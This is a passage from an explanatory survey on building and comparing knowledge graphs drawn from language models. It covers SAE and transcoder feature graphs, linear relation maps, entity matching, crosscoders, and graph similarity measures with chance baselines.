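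For comparison, they also ran a history textbook and a geology textbook through the model. They dropped features that were rarely active in the biology book. They ranked the rest mainly by how much more active they were in the biology book than in the other two, and by how concentrated they were in particular parts of it. From the top 30,000, they then removed any feature that had no description or whose description concerned only the form of words. For each remaining feature, an automated judge checked example sentences to decide whether the concept was visible in them, belonged to biology and was distinctive of the biology book.

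The surviving features are the nodes of the co-occurrence graph. A feature counts as present in a sentence if its strongest activation on any token exceeds a threshold based on that feature's usual range. The weight of an edge is the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of sentences:

J(a, b) = C(a, b) ÷ (C(a) + C(b) − C(a, b))

C(a) is the number of sentences containing feature a, and C(a, b) is the number containing both features. If a lung feature appeared in 40 sentences, an oxygen feature in 60, and both in 20, the weight would be 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. This division stops very common features from dominating the graph. The program then keeps only each feature's strongest edges. The same calculation works for paragraphs, subchapters or chapters.

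The second graph uses a transcoder, which is built like an SAE but predicts the model's next step instead of copying its input. This one reads the activations at layer 20 and predicts the change that leads to layer 21. It does so through about 16,000 sparse units called latents, each with a direction it reads from and a direction it writes to. The edge from feature a in layer 20 to feature b in layer 21 has a weight for each passage, which is the sum over all tokens i and latents k of

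on(i, a) × A(a, k) × t(i, k) × G(b, k) × on(i, b)

Each "on" term is 1 if its feature is active on that token and 0 otherwise, and t(i, k) is how strongly latent k fires. A(a, k) measures how well feature a's direction matches what the latent reads, and G(b, k) measures how well feature b matches what the latent writes. Negative matches count as zero.

The contribution is zero if any of the five terms is zero, so both features and the latent must be active on the same token. An edge therefore cannot show attention carrying information from one token to another, and because negative matches count as zero, it cannot show one feature suppressing another. Multiplying A by G and summing over latents, without the activity terms, gives a static graph of the connections the transcoder could support on any text. Even one sentence can produce a dense graph, so Winnicki and colleagues merge related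 features into "supernodes" for display, unless an active edge connects features within the group.

To label a co-occurrence edge, a program collects sentences containing both features and sentences containing only one. An automated step checks that both concepts are present and then proposes a short phrase for the relation. One edge joined a feature described as "yellow" to one described as "national parks". The shared sentences were mostly about Yellowstone, so the link had little to do with colour. For transcoder edges, the program uses the sentences with the strongest evidence for that connection, and the label has to describe a direction.

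Winnicki and colleagues compared the co-occurrence graph with the textbook's chapter structure. In the sentence-level graph, 87% of the total edge weight joined features that belonged mainly to the same chapter. The share was 81% in the paragraph-level graph and 23% in the chapter-level graph. The graph picks up topics, but this is less surprising because the filter had already favoured features concentrated in particular parts of the book. The study gives no chance baseline for these figures, and it illustrates its edge labels with examples instead of reporting how often they are right. It covers one model, one pair of neighbouring layers and one book.

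### What an edge between features means

A co-occurrence edge is based on sentences from the textbook, which the model did not write. "The lungs do not store much oxygen" would strengthen the link between lungs and oxygen as much as a sentence claiming that they do. A fair comparison requires giving two models the same textbook, but their graphs would then probably look alike partly because the text was the same, which makes some of their agreement misleading.

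Outside language, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, tested how far such organisation reflects causes. The study examined two models trained on gene activity in single cells, Geneformer and scGPT. It linked features that were active together more often than chance would predict:

PMI(i, j) = log₂ [P(i, j) ÷ (P(i) × P(j))]

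P(i) is how often feature i is active, and P(i, j) is how often features i and j are active together. In Geneformer, the features formed 141 groups with recognisable themes, such as cell division and metabolism. The models had learned which genes go together, but little about which genes control others. Kendiukhov tested this with data from cells in which researchers had suppressed one of 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Suppressing the factor produced a response specific to the genes it controls in only three of the 48 cases. Adding data from other tissues to the SAE's training raised this number to five.

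Kendiukhov also switched off 50 Geneformer features one at a time. In the median case, predictions for genes linked to the feature's theme changed 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. Single features can therefore causally affect a model's output even when the links between them carry little information about biology.

Winnicki and colleagues describe their transcoder edges as an explanation of "candidate concept flow", not as proof of a unique causal structure. A stronger test would be to switch off feature a and see whether feature b weakens. A readable phrase on the edge doesn't provide that evidence, because the labelling step uses example sentences and never intervenes in the model.

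### Retraining the autoencoder

Retraining the SAE may change the graph's nodes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. By this standard, two SAEs for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, while two much larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features appeared in only one.

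Gerasimov and colleagues found more overlap among 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, where a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. They used a looser matching rule that compared only decoder directions. Their SAEs were also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller SAEs overlap more. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The type of SAE also made a large difference, as shown below for SAEs with similar numbers of active features.

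| SAE type | Variation in activations reproduced | Features in at least 95% of other runs | Features in at most 5% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, SAEs that reproduced the activations more accurately had less stable features. Longer training made features more stable, but only up to a point. For TopK SAEs, the share of features that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%.

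Unstable features matter less than stable ones. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, and many responded to punctuation or fragments of words. As a group, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs nearly always recovered the other 80, but the ones in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many pairs of axes describe a plane equally well, and each run found different ones. A feature may therefore be missing from a second SAE because that SAE divided the same region differently.

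A readable description does not show that a feature is stable. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations whose description predicted its activity well, but the other SAE had no similar feature. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some of those features still got descriptions that scored highly, but few of them reappeared under a new seed.

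An edge can reappear in a graph only if both of its nodes do. If features survived independently, a 75% survival rate would preserve both endpoints of 56% of edges, and a 30% rate only 9%. The biology graph may do better, since its filter removes the surface-form features that tend to be unstable. But nobody has checked, and checking is hard with Gemma Scope because, as its developers told Paulo and Belrose, every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. As with the RoBERTa graphs, a difference between two models' feature graphs means little until researchers know how much two graphs of the same model differ.

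### Relations as maps

Relation maps avoid this problem because they need no SAE. They also begin with a named relation instead of adding a label at the end. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked at prompts such as "Miles Davis plays the". Partway through the model, there is an activation vector s for Miles Davis. At the last layer, there is a vector o from which the model reads off "trumpet". The computation between them is complicated, but for a given relation the researchers tried to replace it with a single formula:

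o ≈ β W s + b

W is a matrix that describes how small changes in s affect o, b is a fixed vector, and β is a number that corrects W's tendency to underestimate the size of the change. W and b are estimated from eight examples of the relation. Applying the map for "plays the instrument" to another musician should then give that musician's instrument. Repeating this for many subjects and relations would produce labelled edges, much like the triples in an elicited graph.

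Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. For 48% of the relations, the map reproduced the model's own answer for most subjects. It failed badly for chief executives. GPT-J correctly named those of 69 companies, but no linear method matched more than 6% of its answers. They suggest that there may be too many possible names to encode in this way at one layer. A graph built from these maps would therefore omit some facts that the model can state. The tests checked only the first token of each answer and included only facts that GPT-J got right.

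These edges have better causal support than co-occurrence edges. Inverting the map gives the change to s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". When the researchers made such changes inside the model, its answer usually changed as predicted for the relations where the map worked well. The maps can also recover facts that the model fails to output. In one test, prompts repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. GPT-J's top answer was correct 2% of the time, while the map's was correct 54% of the time.

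*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why such simple maps can work. It proves that a small transformer can store facts by making each subject's vector a combination of vectors for its attributes, such as birthplace and occupation. A later part of the network only has to select the attribute that the question asks for. The length of the vectors needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of subjects, so going from a thousand subjects to a million roughly doubles it. Small transformers trained on artificial facts developed this structure. When the researchers froze the selecting part and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, that part retrieved new facts without retraining. The evidence from full-sized language models is preliminary.

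The maps are less specific than their names suggest. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a personal characteristic were largely interchangeable, each matching the expected answer about 65% of the time. Maps for a landmark's country and for a country where people speak a given language also worked on each other's subjects. They conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as "country", rather than encoding one particular relation. An edge labelled "located in" may therefore show only that the model associates a landmark with a country.

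These broad properties may be more useful than individual relations for comparing models. Christ and colleagues found that relations fell into similar groups in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B, but they showed this with heat maps and did not measure how closely the models agree.

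## How can the entities, relations and features of two models be matched?

Comparing two models' knowledge graphs requires first deciding which nodes and edges stand for the same thing, and mistakes at this step can determine the result. If one graph contains (Allianz, headquarters, Munich) and the other contains (Allianz SE, headquarteredIn, Munich), a program that compares the text of the triples finds no match, although both express the same fact about the same insurer. Missed matches like this make the models appear to diverge more than they do. If one graph covers Munich the city and the other covers *Munich*, the 2005 film, the same program counts a shared entity where there is none and overstates their agreement.

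Small error rates compound, because a triple matches only if its subject, relation and object all match. For example, two graphs might express the same 100 facts in different words, and a method might find 90% of the true matches for entities and 90% for relations. If the misses are independent, the method matches only about 73 of the 100 triples (0.9³). The Jaccard similarity is then 73 ÷ 127, or 0.57, even though the two models agree completely.

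### Names and descriptions

The simplest method compares names after removing differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. It fails to match nicknames and longer forms of a name, and it merges all entities that share a name. GPTKB 2.0 contains 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law" and 113 called "Terminal 1". Hu and colleagues worked out that if names served as identifiers, the graph would have 2.3 million entities instead of 1.6 million, and 131,990 distinct entities would collapse into 41,275 names. The name-based version lists 365 members of the eurozone, compared with 30 in GPTKB 2.0 and 21 in reality.

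A looser method, which GPTKB used to merge relation names, accepts a match when the similarity of two names' embeddings exceeds a threshold. This can match "Île-de-France" to "Île-de-France region", but similar names often belong to different things, such as the Treaty of Paris and the Treaty of Hubertusburg, both from 1763. A higher threshold prevents some of these errors but misses more true matches. No threshold can separate the city of Munich from the film *Munich*, because identical names have a similarity of 1.

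A language model can match entities better if it sees a description of each one along with its name. Two graphs with 1.6 million entities each have about 2.5 trillion possible pairs, too many for the model to check. In practice, a program uses embeddings to shortlist candidates and the model chooses among them, so it misses any true match that isn't on the list.

### How accurate is a language model's judgement?

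The best measurements of this method come from GPTKB 2.0 and GPTKB Studio, which use it to merge duplicates within one model's graph during the crawl. When GPT-5.1 produces (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich), GPTKB 2.0 retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini receives the triple and the candidates' descriptions, then picks one, rejects them all or answers that it is unsure. Here, GPT-5-mini should reject the city of Munich because a city is unlikely to be an actor's "notable work".

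GPT-5.1 then writes a one-sentence description of the new entity, and GPT-5-mini compares it with the descriptions of entities that have exactly the same name. This second round is for names like "Faculty of Law", where the first list may not include the right candidate. In a test crawl without the second round, the program wrongly merged 5 of 100 new entities into existing ones. In 22 of another 100 cases, the program merged the new entity into one that had duplicates elsewhere in the graph.

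Hu and colleagues checked 100 decisions of each kind by hand. Merges were correct 98% of the time when the names were identical and 91% when they differed. For example, the program correctly merged "The Big Apple" into New York City. All 100 pairs that the program had kept apart despite identical names were different entities. For 5 of 100 entities, the checkers found an unmerged duplicate among the 20 closest names. Even a careful person might make some of the program's errors, such as merging Eleonora Gonzaga, the mother of a sixteenth-century duke of Urbino, into an empress of the same name who lived a century later.

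In GPTKB Studio's crawls on ancient Babylon, Llama 3.3 70B supplied the facts and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B decided which names referred to the same entity. This reduced an average of 1,195 names to 662 entities. Giordano and colleagues sampled merges from all their test crawls and judged 78% of them correct. The sample had only 61 merges, so the 95% confidence interval is 66% to 89%. Most errors merged related but distinct things. For example, the program merged "Sonnengott", German for "sun god", into Shamash, a particular sun god. The version without disambiguation made the opposite error and kept Allianz, Allianz SE and Allianz Group as three entities.

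Studio also has a cautious setting, which considers a candidate with a different name only if the two names are similar enough.

| Babylon crawl | Names | Entities | Triples | Sampled merges judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disambiguation | 1,561 | 1,561 | 9,533 | – |
| Standard | 1,195 | 662 | 5,191 | 73% |
| Cautious | 1,729 | 1,104 | 8,723 | 87% |

Giordano and colleagues describe the larger number of entities as a drawback of caution, because more duplicates survive. But the number of names per entity fell only from 1.8 to 1.6, so duplicates within a fixed set of names do not explain the whole increase. The cautious crawl also produced more names, probably because the program questions the model about each surviving duplicate and gets new names. One setting can thus change the size of a graph by two-thirds with the same model and topic.

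Studio's merges were less accurate than GPTKB 2.0's, but the reason is unclear because the models, topics and samples all differed. A crawl limited to Babylon may contain more names that are easy to confuse.

Neither evaluation matched graphs from two different models. Doing so raises a further problem because each model writes its own descriptions. If one describes a minor politician as a senator and the other as a footballer, a judge comparing the descriptions will probably conclude that they refer to two people. The comparison then records two unshared entities instead of a disagreement about one person.

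### Wikidata and the surrounding edges

Linking both graphs to Wikidata is stricter. Two entities match only if a program links them to the same Wikidata entry, and Wikidata already has separate entries for the city of Munich and the film. But many entities have no entry. In a sample of 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0, 36.8% had none. Human checkers could verify 90.5% of the missing entities they examined, so the model had not invented most of them. Most were obscure, and 89% appeared fewer than five times in the graph. Models probably agree more about famous entities than about obscure ones. If so, a comparison restricted to entities with Wikidata entries will overstate their agreement.

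Entity alignment, another standard technique from database research, matches nodes using the edges around them. It starts from a few pairs that are known to match, such as Boston in both graphs. If "MBTA" in one graph and "Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority" in the other both link to Boston and to the same subway lines, the program accepts them as a match and uses that pair to find others. Many systems train embeddings of both graphs so that the known pairs are close together, then match each remaining node to the nearest node from the other graph. This can work even when the names are in different languages.

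Entity alignment assumes that the same entity has similar neighbours in both graphs. This is reasonable for two databases about the same world, but a comparison of language models is supposed to measure how similar those neighbours are. Entities on which the models disagree will tend to go unmatched, so the matched parts will look more alike than the full graphs are. It seems safer to match entities by name and description and use the edges only for scoring. Alignment would also have few neighbours to compare for rare entities, and 55.6% of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 occur only once.

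### Why relations are harder

An entity usually refers to something that exists outside the graph, whereas a relation is largely a choice of wording. When that wording is unrestricted, a model produces hundreds of thousands of relations, even after merging. In Hu and colleagues' manual checks of GPTKB 2.0, 89% of relation merges and 91% of relation splits were correct, compared with 94.5% of entity merges and 97.5% of entity splits.

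Most of those relations are therefore not leftover duplicates. Many exist because some facts have too many parts for a triple. A distance involves two places and a number, so GPT-5.1 put one of the places into the relation's name, as in (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km). Another model might produce (Dresden, distanceToChemnitz, 75km), which is the same fact, but a program should not merge the two relations, because they are not synonyms. Similarly, a program can match (Bavaria, capital, Munich) with (Munich, capitalOf, Bavaria) only if it treats capitalOf as the reverse of capital.

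Wrongly merging two relations also affects more triples than wrongly merging two entities, because it affects every triple that uses the relation, not just those about one person or place. To save money, GPTKB 2.0's program judges each relation name once and treats every later use as the same relation. Hu and colleagues consider this safe because relation names rarely have two meanings, but that may not hold between models. For example, "plays" could introduce an instrument in one graph and a sporting position in the other.

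A comparison that ignores relation names and checks only whether two entities are linked would count (X, defended, Y) and (X, attacked, Y) as agreement. The alternative is to give every model a fixed list of relations. This makes matching easy, but the tests of different prompts showed that it can halve the number of known facts a model returns.

### Shared inputs and correlated features

Neighbour graphs built from activations avoid most of these problems, because researchers feed the same items to every model. The node for "poodle" in one graph therefore corresponds to the node for "poodle" in the other. If the models treat the word differently, its edges differ between the graphs.

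SAE features have no such correspondence, because each SAE numbers its features in an arbitrary order. The usual solution is to run the same text through both models and look for features that are active on the same tokens. The measure is the Pearson correlation:

r(i, j) = average of [(aᵢ − mean aᵢ) × (bⱼ − mean bⱼ)] ÷ (sᵢ × sⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of feature i in model A and feature j in model B on the same token, and sᵢ and sⱼ are their standard deviations. The average runs over all tokens. Each feature in A is paired with the feature in B that gives the highest r.

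Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used this method on a million tokens to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a model of similar size without attention heads. The average best correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds and 0.81 between two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. Because those two SAEs describe the same model, 0.81 serves as a retest ceiling, and about 0.19 of the 0.26 by which the Pythia–Mamba score falls short of 1 appears even when there is no difference between models.

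The pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word, suffix or punctuation mark. Pairs of more complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two such features might respond to the same theme but react most strongly to different examples of it. A strict cutoff would therefore keep the simple features and discard many of the concepts needed for a knowledge graph.

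Choosing the highest correlation also gives every feature a partner, even when the match is poor. To address this, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, removed features that responded mainly to spaces, punctuation and padding, kept only pairs that shared at least one keyword among their five strongest tokens, and dropped cases where several features had the same partner. Removing the punctuation-like pairs raised the similarity between models significantly. The filters are reasonable, but they favor features that agree, so the resulting score applies only to the features that remained. As Gerasimov and colleagues found with retrained SAEs, a feature without a partner may still belong to a region of activation space that both dictionaries cover.

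Both of these studies compared models with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. With different tokenizers, the activations no longer line up, because "1989" may be one token in one model and two, "198" and "9", in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken solve this by comparing the text of the tokens and extending whichever side is shorter until the two match. They then use the activation at the last token on each side, which can contain information from the tokens before it. This method aligned over 99% of 1,000 text samples for each of two model pairs. Most failures were chat messages with unusual characters, such as emoji or curly quotation marks.

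### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids matching separate dictionaries by learning one dictionary for both models from the start. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the technique at Anthropic. The crosscoder reads both models' activations for the same piece of text and computes a single strength fⱼ for each feature j. It then rebuilds each model's activations separately:

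ĥ_A = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼᴬ + b_A

ĥ_B = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼᴮ + b_B

Each feature j has a direction in model A, dⱼᴬ, and another in model B, dⱼᴮ. The two directions may look very different, but they share the index j and are active together, so they are already paired. The b terms are constants.

The lengths of the directions show which model uses a feature. If a feature does not help to rebuild model A's activations, training should shrink dⱼᴬ towards zero. The usual score is

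Δ(j) = ½ × [1 + (|dⱼᴮ| − |dⱼᴬ|) ÷ max(|dⱼᴬ|, |dⱼᴮ|)]

The relative norm difference equals 0 if only model A uses the feature, 1 if only model B does, and 0.5 if the feature's decoder vectors have the same length in both models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts features from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those below 0.1 or above 0.9 as exclusive to one model. For example, lengths of 0.1 in A and 2 in B give 0.975, so the feature counts as exclusive to B.

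### Falsely exclusive features

Minder and colleagues found that the original crosscoder labels many features as exclusive when both models have them. They compared Gemma 2 2B before and after its training as a chat model (A and B here). The cause was the penalty that keeps the features sparse:

penalty = Σⱼ fⱼ × (|dⱼᴬ| + |dⱼᴮ|)

The penalty creates two problems. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in A, shrinking its direction in A to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. In the second problem, latent decoupling, the crosscoder rebuilds the concept in A from different features than it uses in B. In the simplest case, it replaces one shared feature with two exclusive ones, one for each model. The penalty is the same either way, because fⱼ|dⱼᴬ| + fⱼ|dⱼᴮ| has the same total whether the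 two terms come from one feature or two.

Latent scaling tests whether a supposedly chat-only feature is really specific to the chat model. It finds the multiple of the feature's chat direction that best explains the base model's activations, then does the same for the chat model's activations. If the first multiple divided by the second is near zero, the feature is specific to the chat model, and if the ratio is near one, both models have it. Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed a version of this test.

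The fix is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of text. Nothing then pushes the directions towards zero, and two features count twice as much towards the limit as one. Most chat-only features then passed the test. Minder and colleagues also added chat-only features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions remained from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens they measured, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, features with a higher Δ were not more important. Their main tests covered one middle layer of a small model, but later crosscoder work, including *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparisons, also uses BatchTopK.

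Even with BatchTopK, crosscoders favour shared features, because one feature that serves both models reduces two reconstruction errors at once. In a standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had directions in Qwen with lengths clearly above zero. In their variant, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve some features for each model and fix the other model's direction at exactly zero. Because this design assumes that the reserved features are exclusive to one model, they test exclusivity separately. They translate a feature into the other model with a linear map trained without the crosscoder, and check whether strengthening it there has the same effect on the answers. If it does not, this shows only that the other model has no equivalent direction, since that model may represent the same concept in another way.

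A control can show how many exclusive features would appear by chance. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, compares each crosscoder with a control whose conditions do not differ systematically. It counts the conditions as separated only if the crosscoder has at least twice as many condition-specific features as the control. A comparison of two language models could use the same kind of baseline.

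False agreement is the greater danger when a dictionary is trained to be shared. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four models of about a billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. For half of the training, the models choose the active features by a joint vote, which guarantees that they agree. The researchers therefore also measured agreement when each model chose alone. An earlier method, SPARC, had higher correlations under joint voting, but SharedSAE did better when the models chose separately. Choosing separately, all four models picked the same 59 of 128 features per token on average, and the typical feature's activity correlated at 0.785 between models. That is 1.8 times the figure for separate SAEs matched afterwards, although some of the gain may come from training that rewarded agreement.

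Features that match in activity may still affect the models' outputs differently. Descriptions of one model's features often fitted the matching features in the others, but a score for each feature's effect on the model's output correlated at only 0.48 between models. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models share many of their features but partly differ in how they use them.

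## How is the similarity of two graphs scored, and what counts as high?

After researchers match the nodes and relations of two graphs, they score how similar the graphs are. Some measures compare content, which is the entities or triples that appear in both graphs. Others compare shape, which is the pattern of edges regardless of what the nodes stand for. For graphs built from activations, researchers usually check whether the same items are neighbours in both models. Two graphs can score as identical on one measure and completely different on another, and a score of 0.73 can be no higher than chance would produce.

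### Content

The most common measure is Jaccard similarity, which also set the edge weights in the biology graph:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B| = shared items ÷ items in either set

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* illustrates the Jaccard score (J) with two tiny crawls. One finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, the other Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. They share one exact name out of four, so J is 0.25. The F1 score for the same sets is 0.40 (2 × 1 ÷ 5), so a Jaccard score from one study can't be compared directly with an F1 score from another.

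Jaccard similarity penalises differences in size as well as in wording. If one graph has 1,000 entities and the other has 100, all of them also in the larger graph, J is only 0.1. Dividing the number of shared entities by the size of the smaller set instead gives 1, which shows that one set contains the other, but this makes it too easy for a graph with very few entities to score highly.

To allow for different wording, the same study counts semantic matches. An item matches if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to some item in the other set:

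M(A → B) = matched items in A ÷ all items in A

score = ½ × [M(A → B) + M(B → A)]

"Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" now match, so two of the three items in the first set and both items in the second have a match. The average of 66.7% and 100% is 83.3%. This measure lets several items match the same one, so a temple that a crawl lists under five names is counted five times. The average can also hide an imbalance, because 55% may mean 55% in each direction or 100% in one and 10% in the other.

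The average cosine-based Hausdorff similarity drops the threshold and uses each item's best similarity directly:

H(A, B) = ½ × [average best similarity of A's items to B + average best similarity of B's items to A]

The Babylonian example scores 0.83. This version of the Hausdorff distance averages over all items, whereas the classic version depends only on the worst-matched one. Its weakness is that every item adds something to the score, however poor its nearest match. For crawls on deliberately unrelated topics, Jaccard similarity was 0.0 and semantic matches were 0%, but the Hausdorff score was 0.44. A score of 0.72 is therefore only halfway between unrelated and identical.

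Soft scores for whole triples have the same problem. G-BERTScore, described in *Can LLMs be Good Graph Judge for Knowledge Graph Construction?* (2024), treats each triple as a sentence and measures how similar the sentences are. In *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025), a Mistral model's graphs scored 11.4% against the correct graphs on exact triples and 81.8% on G-BERTScore. In another test, the exact score was 31.1%, but G-BERTScore was only slightly higher than before, at 85.5%. Any reasonable model seems likely to score in the top half of G-BERTScore's range.

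### Shape

Measures of a graph's shape can ignore node names. *Statistics of High-Throughput Characterization of Microbial Interactions* (2022) distinguishes two cases. If the nodes of two networks correspond, we can ask whether the same nodes have similar links. Otherwise, we can only ask whether the networks are "analogous".

To see the difference, suppose that two models produce these graphs:

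| Model A | Model B |
|---|---|
| (Babylon, ruler, Hammurabi) | (Hammurabi, father, Sin-Muballit) |
| (Babylon, ruler, Nebuchadnezzar) | (Hammurabi, son, Samsu-iluna) |
| (Babylon, temple, Marduk Temple) | (Hammurabi, rival, Rim-Sin) |

The graphs have no triple in common, so their Jaccard similarity is 0. But each consists of one central node with three edges leading out of it, so they are identical under any measure that ignores names.

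Degree statistics are the simplest such measure. A node's degree is its number of edges, and the average is 2 × edges ÷ nodes, or 1.5 for both graphs here. Community statistics describe how far a graph splits into tightly linked groups. The usual one is modularity:

Q = Σ_c [L_c ÷ L − (D_c ÷ 2L)²]

L is the number of edges in the graph, L_c is the number inside group c, and D_c is the sum of the degrees of the nodes in that group. Q compares the share of edges inside groups with the share expected if the edges were rewired at random.

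*The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) warns that a handful of summary statistics will always have the same values for many dissimilar networks. In graphs elicited from language models, these statistics also depend on how the crawl is run. Asking for more facts per entity raises the average degree, and stopping the crawl early leaves many nodes with a single edge, regardless of the model's knowledge.

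More detailed measures count small patterns. *End-to-End Ontology Learning with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a motif distance, which compares how often each possible arrangement of three nodes occurs:

distance = ½ × Σ_m |f_m(G) − f_m(G′)|

Here f_m is the share of three-node groups that have arrangement m. Similarly, graph kernels typically count how often each pattern occurs in each graph, multiply the two counts and add up the products. If the patterns include node names, a kernel compares the graphs' content as well as their shape.

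A graph embedding instead summarises each graph as a list of numbers. Swamy and colleagues used 100 numbers per graph. The distance between two lists has no natural maximum and does not show which facts or edges caused the difference.

Graph edit distance can also cover both content and shape:

GED(G, G′) = lowest total cost of edits that turn G into G′

The distance between the two Babylonian graphs is 0 if names are ignored. If names count and each edit adds 1, the distance is 7, because four nodes and three edges need new names. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) points out that one edit in a graph of two nodes is worse than two edits in a graph of 20, so it divides the distance by the largest edit total that the two graphs could require.

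A natural maximum is the number of edits needed to delete one graph and build the other from nothing, which is 14 in this example. The normalised distance is then 0.5, even though the graphs share no fact, because renaming takes fewer edits than rebuilding. The file format also affects the distance. In the materials study, one missing property counts as two edits, because it removes a node and an edge. Exact edit distances take too long to compute for large graphs, so most published values are approximations.

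### Neighbours and distances

For neighbour graphs, the standard measure is the average share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common:

mKNN = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| ÷ k

N_A(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i in model A. If k is ten and the two models share six of their neighbours for "poodle", that item contributes an overlap of 0.6 to the score. But two models could score highly by agreeing on which animals resemble each other and which tools resemble each other, while disagreeing completely about how animals relate to tools.

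You and colleagues therefore also compare the models' minimum spanning trees, each of which has n − 1 edges:

tree overlap = |T_A ∩ T_B| ÷ (n − 1)

You et al. treat this as a global measure because a spanning tree has to link even distant clusters, but most of its edges join nearby items. With 1,024 items in two clusters, the edge between the clusters makes up only 1/1,023 of the score. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the two measures gave almost the same ranking (rank correlation 0.968).

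Both measures capture relational structure, so they ignore distances. Suppose that in one model Paris is 1 unit from Lyon and 3 from Rome, and Lyon is 4 from Rome. In another model, the same three distances are 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. Each city has the same nearest neighbour in both models, and the spanning trees are identical. Both scores are therefore perfect, even though Rome is much farther from the French cities than they are from each other in the first model, and only slightly farther in the second.

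To measure metric geometry as well, You and colleagues give each shared edge a weight between 0 and 1 instead of counting it fully:

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| ÷ τ)

D_A and D_B are the edge's lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model (the 90th percentile). τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 20%, the edge counts for 0.83 when τ is 1, 0.16 when τ is 0.1, and almost nothing when τ is 0.01. Because the formula itself lowers the score as τ shrinks, the drop is less informative than whether a pattern, such as larger models agreeing more, persists.

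Two older measures use the distances or similarities between all pairs of items. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between every pair in each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the activations directly:

CKA = |XᵀY|² ÷ (|XᵀX| × |YᵀY|)

X and Y contain the two models' activations for the same items, with one row per item and the average subtracted, and |·| is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating or uniformly rescaling one model's activations does not change CKA. CKA is high when pairs of items that are similar in one model are also similar in the other, so a few very large differences between items can dominate it.

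### The chance baseline

Suppose that two models are tested on a list of facts. Model A lacks a share p of them, model B lacks a share q, and the gaps are unrelated. A fact is missing from both with probability pq and from at least one with probability p + q − pq. The expected Jaccard similarity of the two sets of missing facts is therefore

E(J) = pq ÷ (p + q − pq)

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) proved this formula in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods* for ecologists who want to know whether two species share more islands than chance would predict. If two unrelated models know 10% and 20% of the facts, the expected similarity is 0.02 ÷ 0.28, or 0.07, for the facts they know and 0.72 ÷ 0.98, or 0.73, for the facts they lack. Unrelated models can therefore look very similar when they are compared by what they lack.

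The table shows this case for a list of 100 facts, and one where the two models do have something in common.

| | Unrelated models | Related models |
|---|---|---|
| Both lack the fact | 72 | 76 |
| Only A lacks it | 18 | 14 |
| Only B lacks it | 8 | 4 |
| Both know it | 2 | 6 |
| Jaccard similarity of missing facts | 0.73 | 0.81 |
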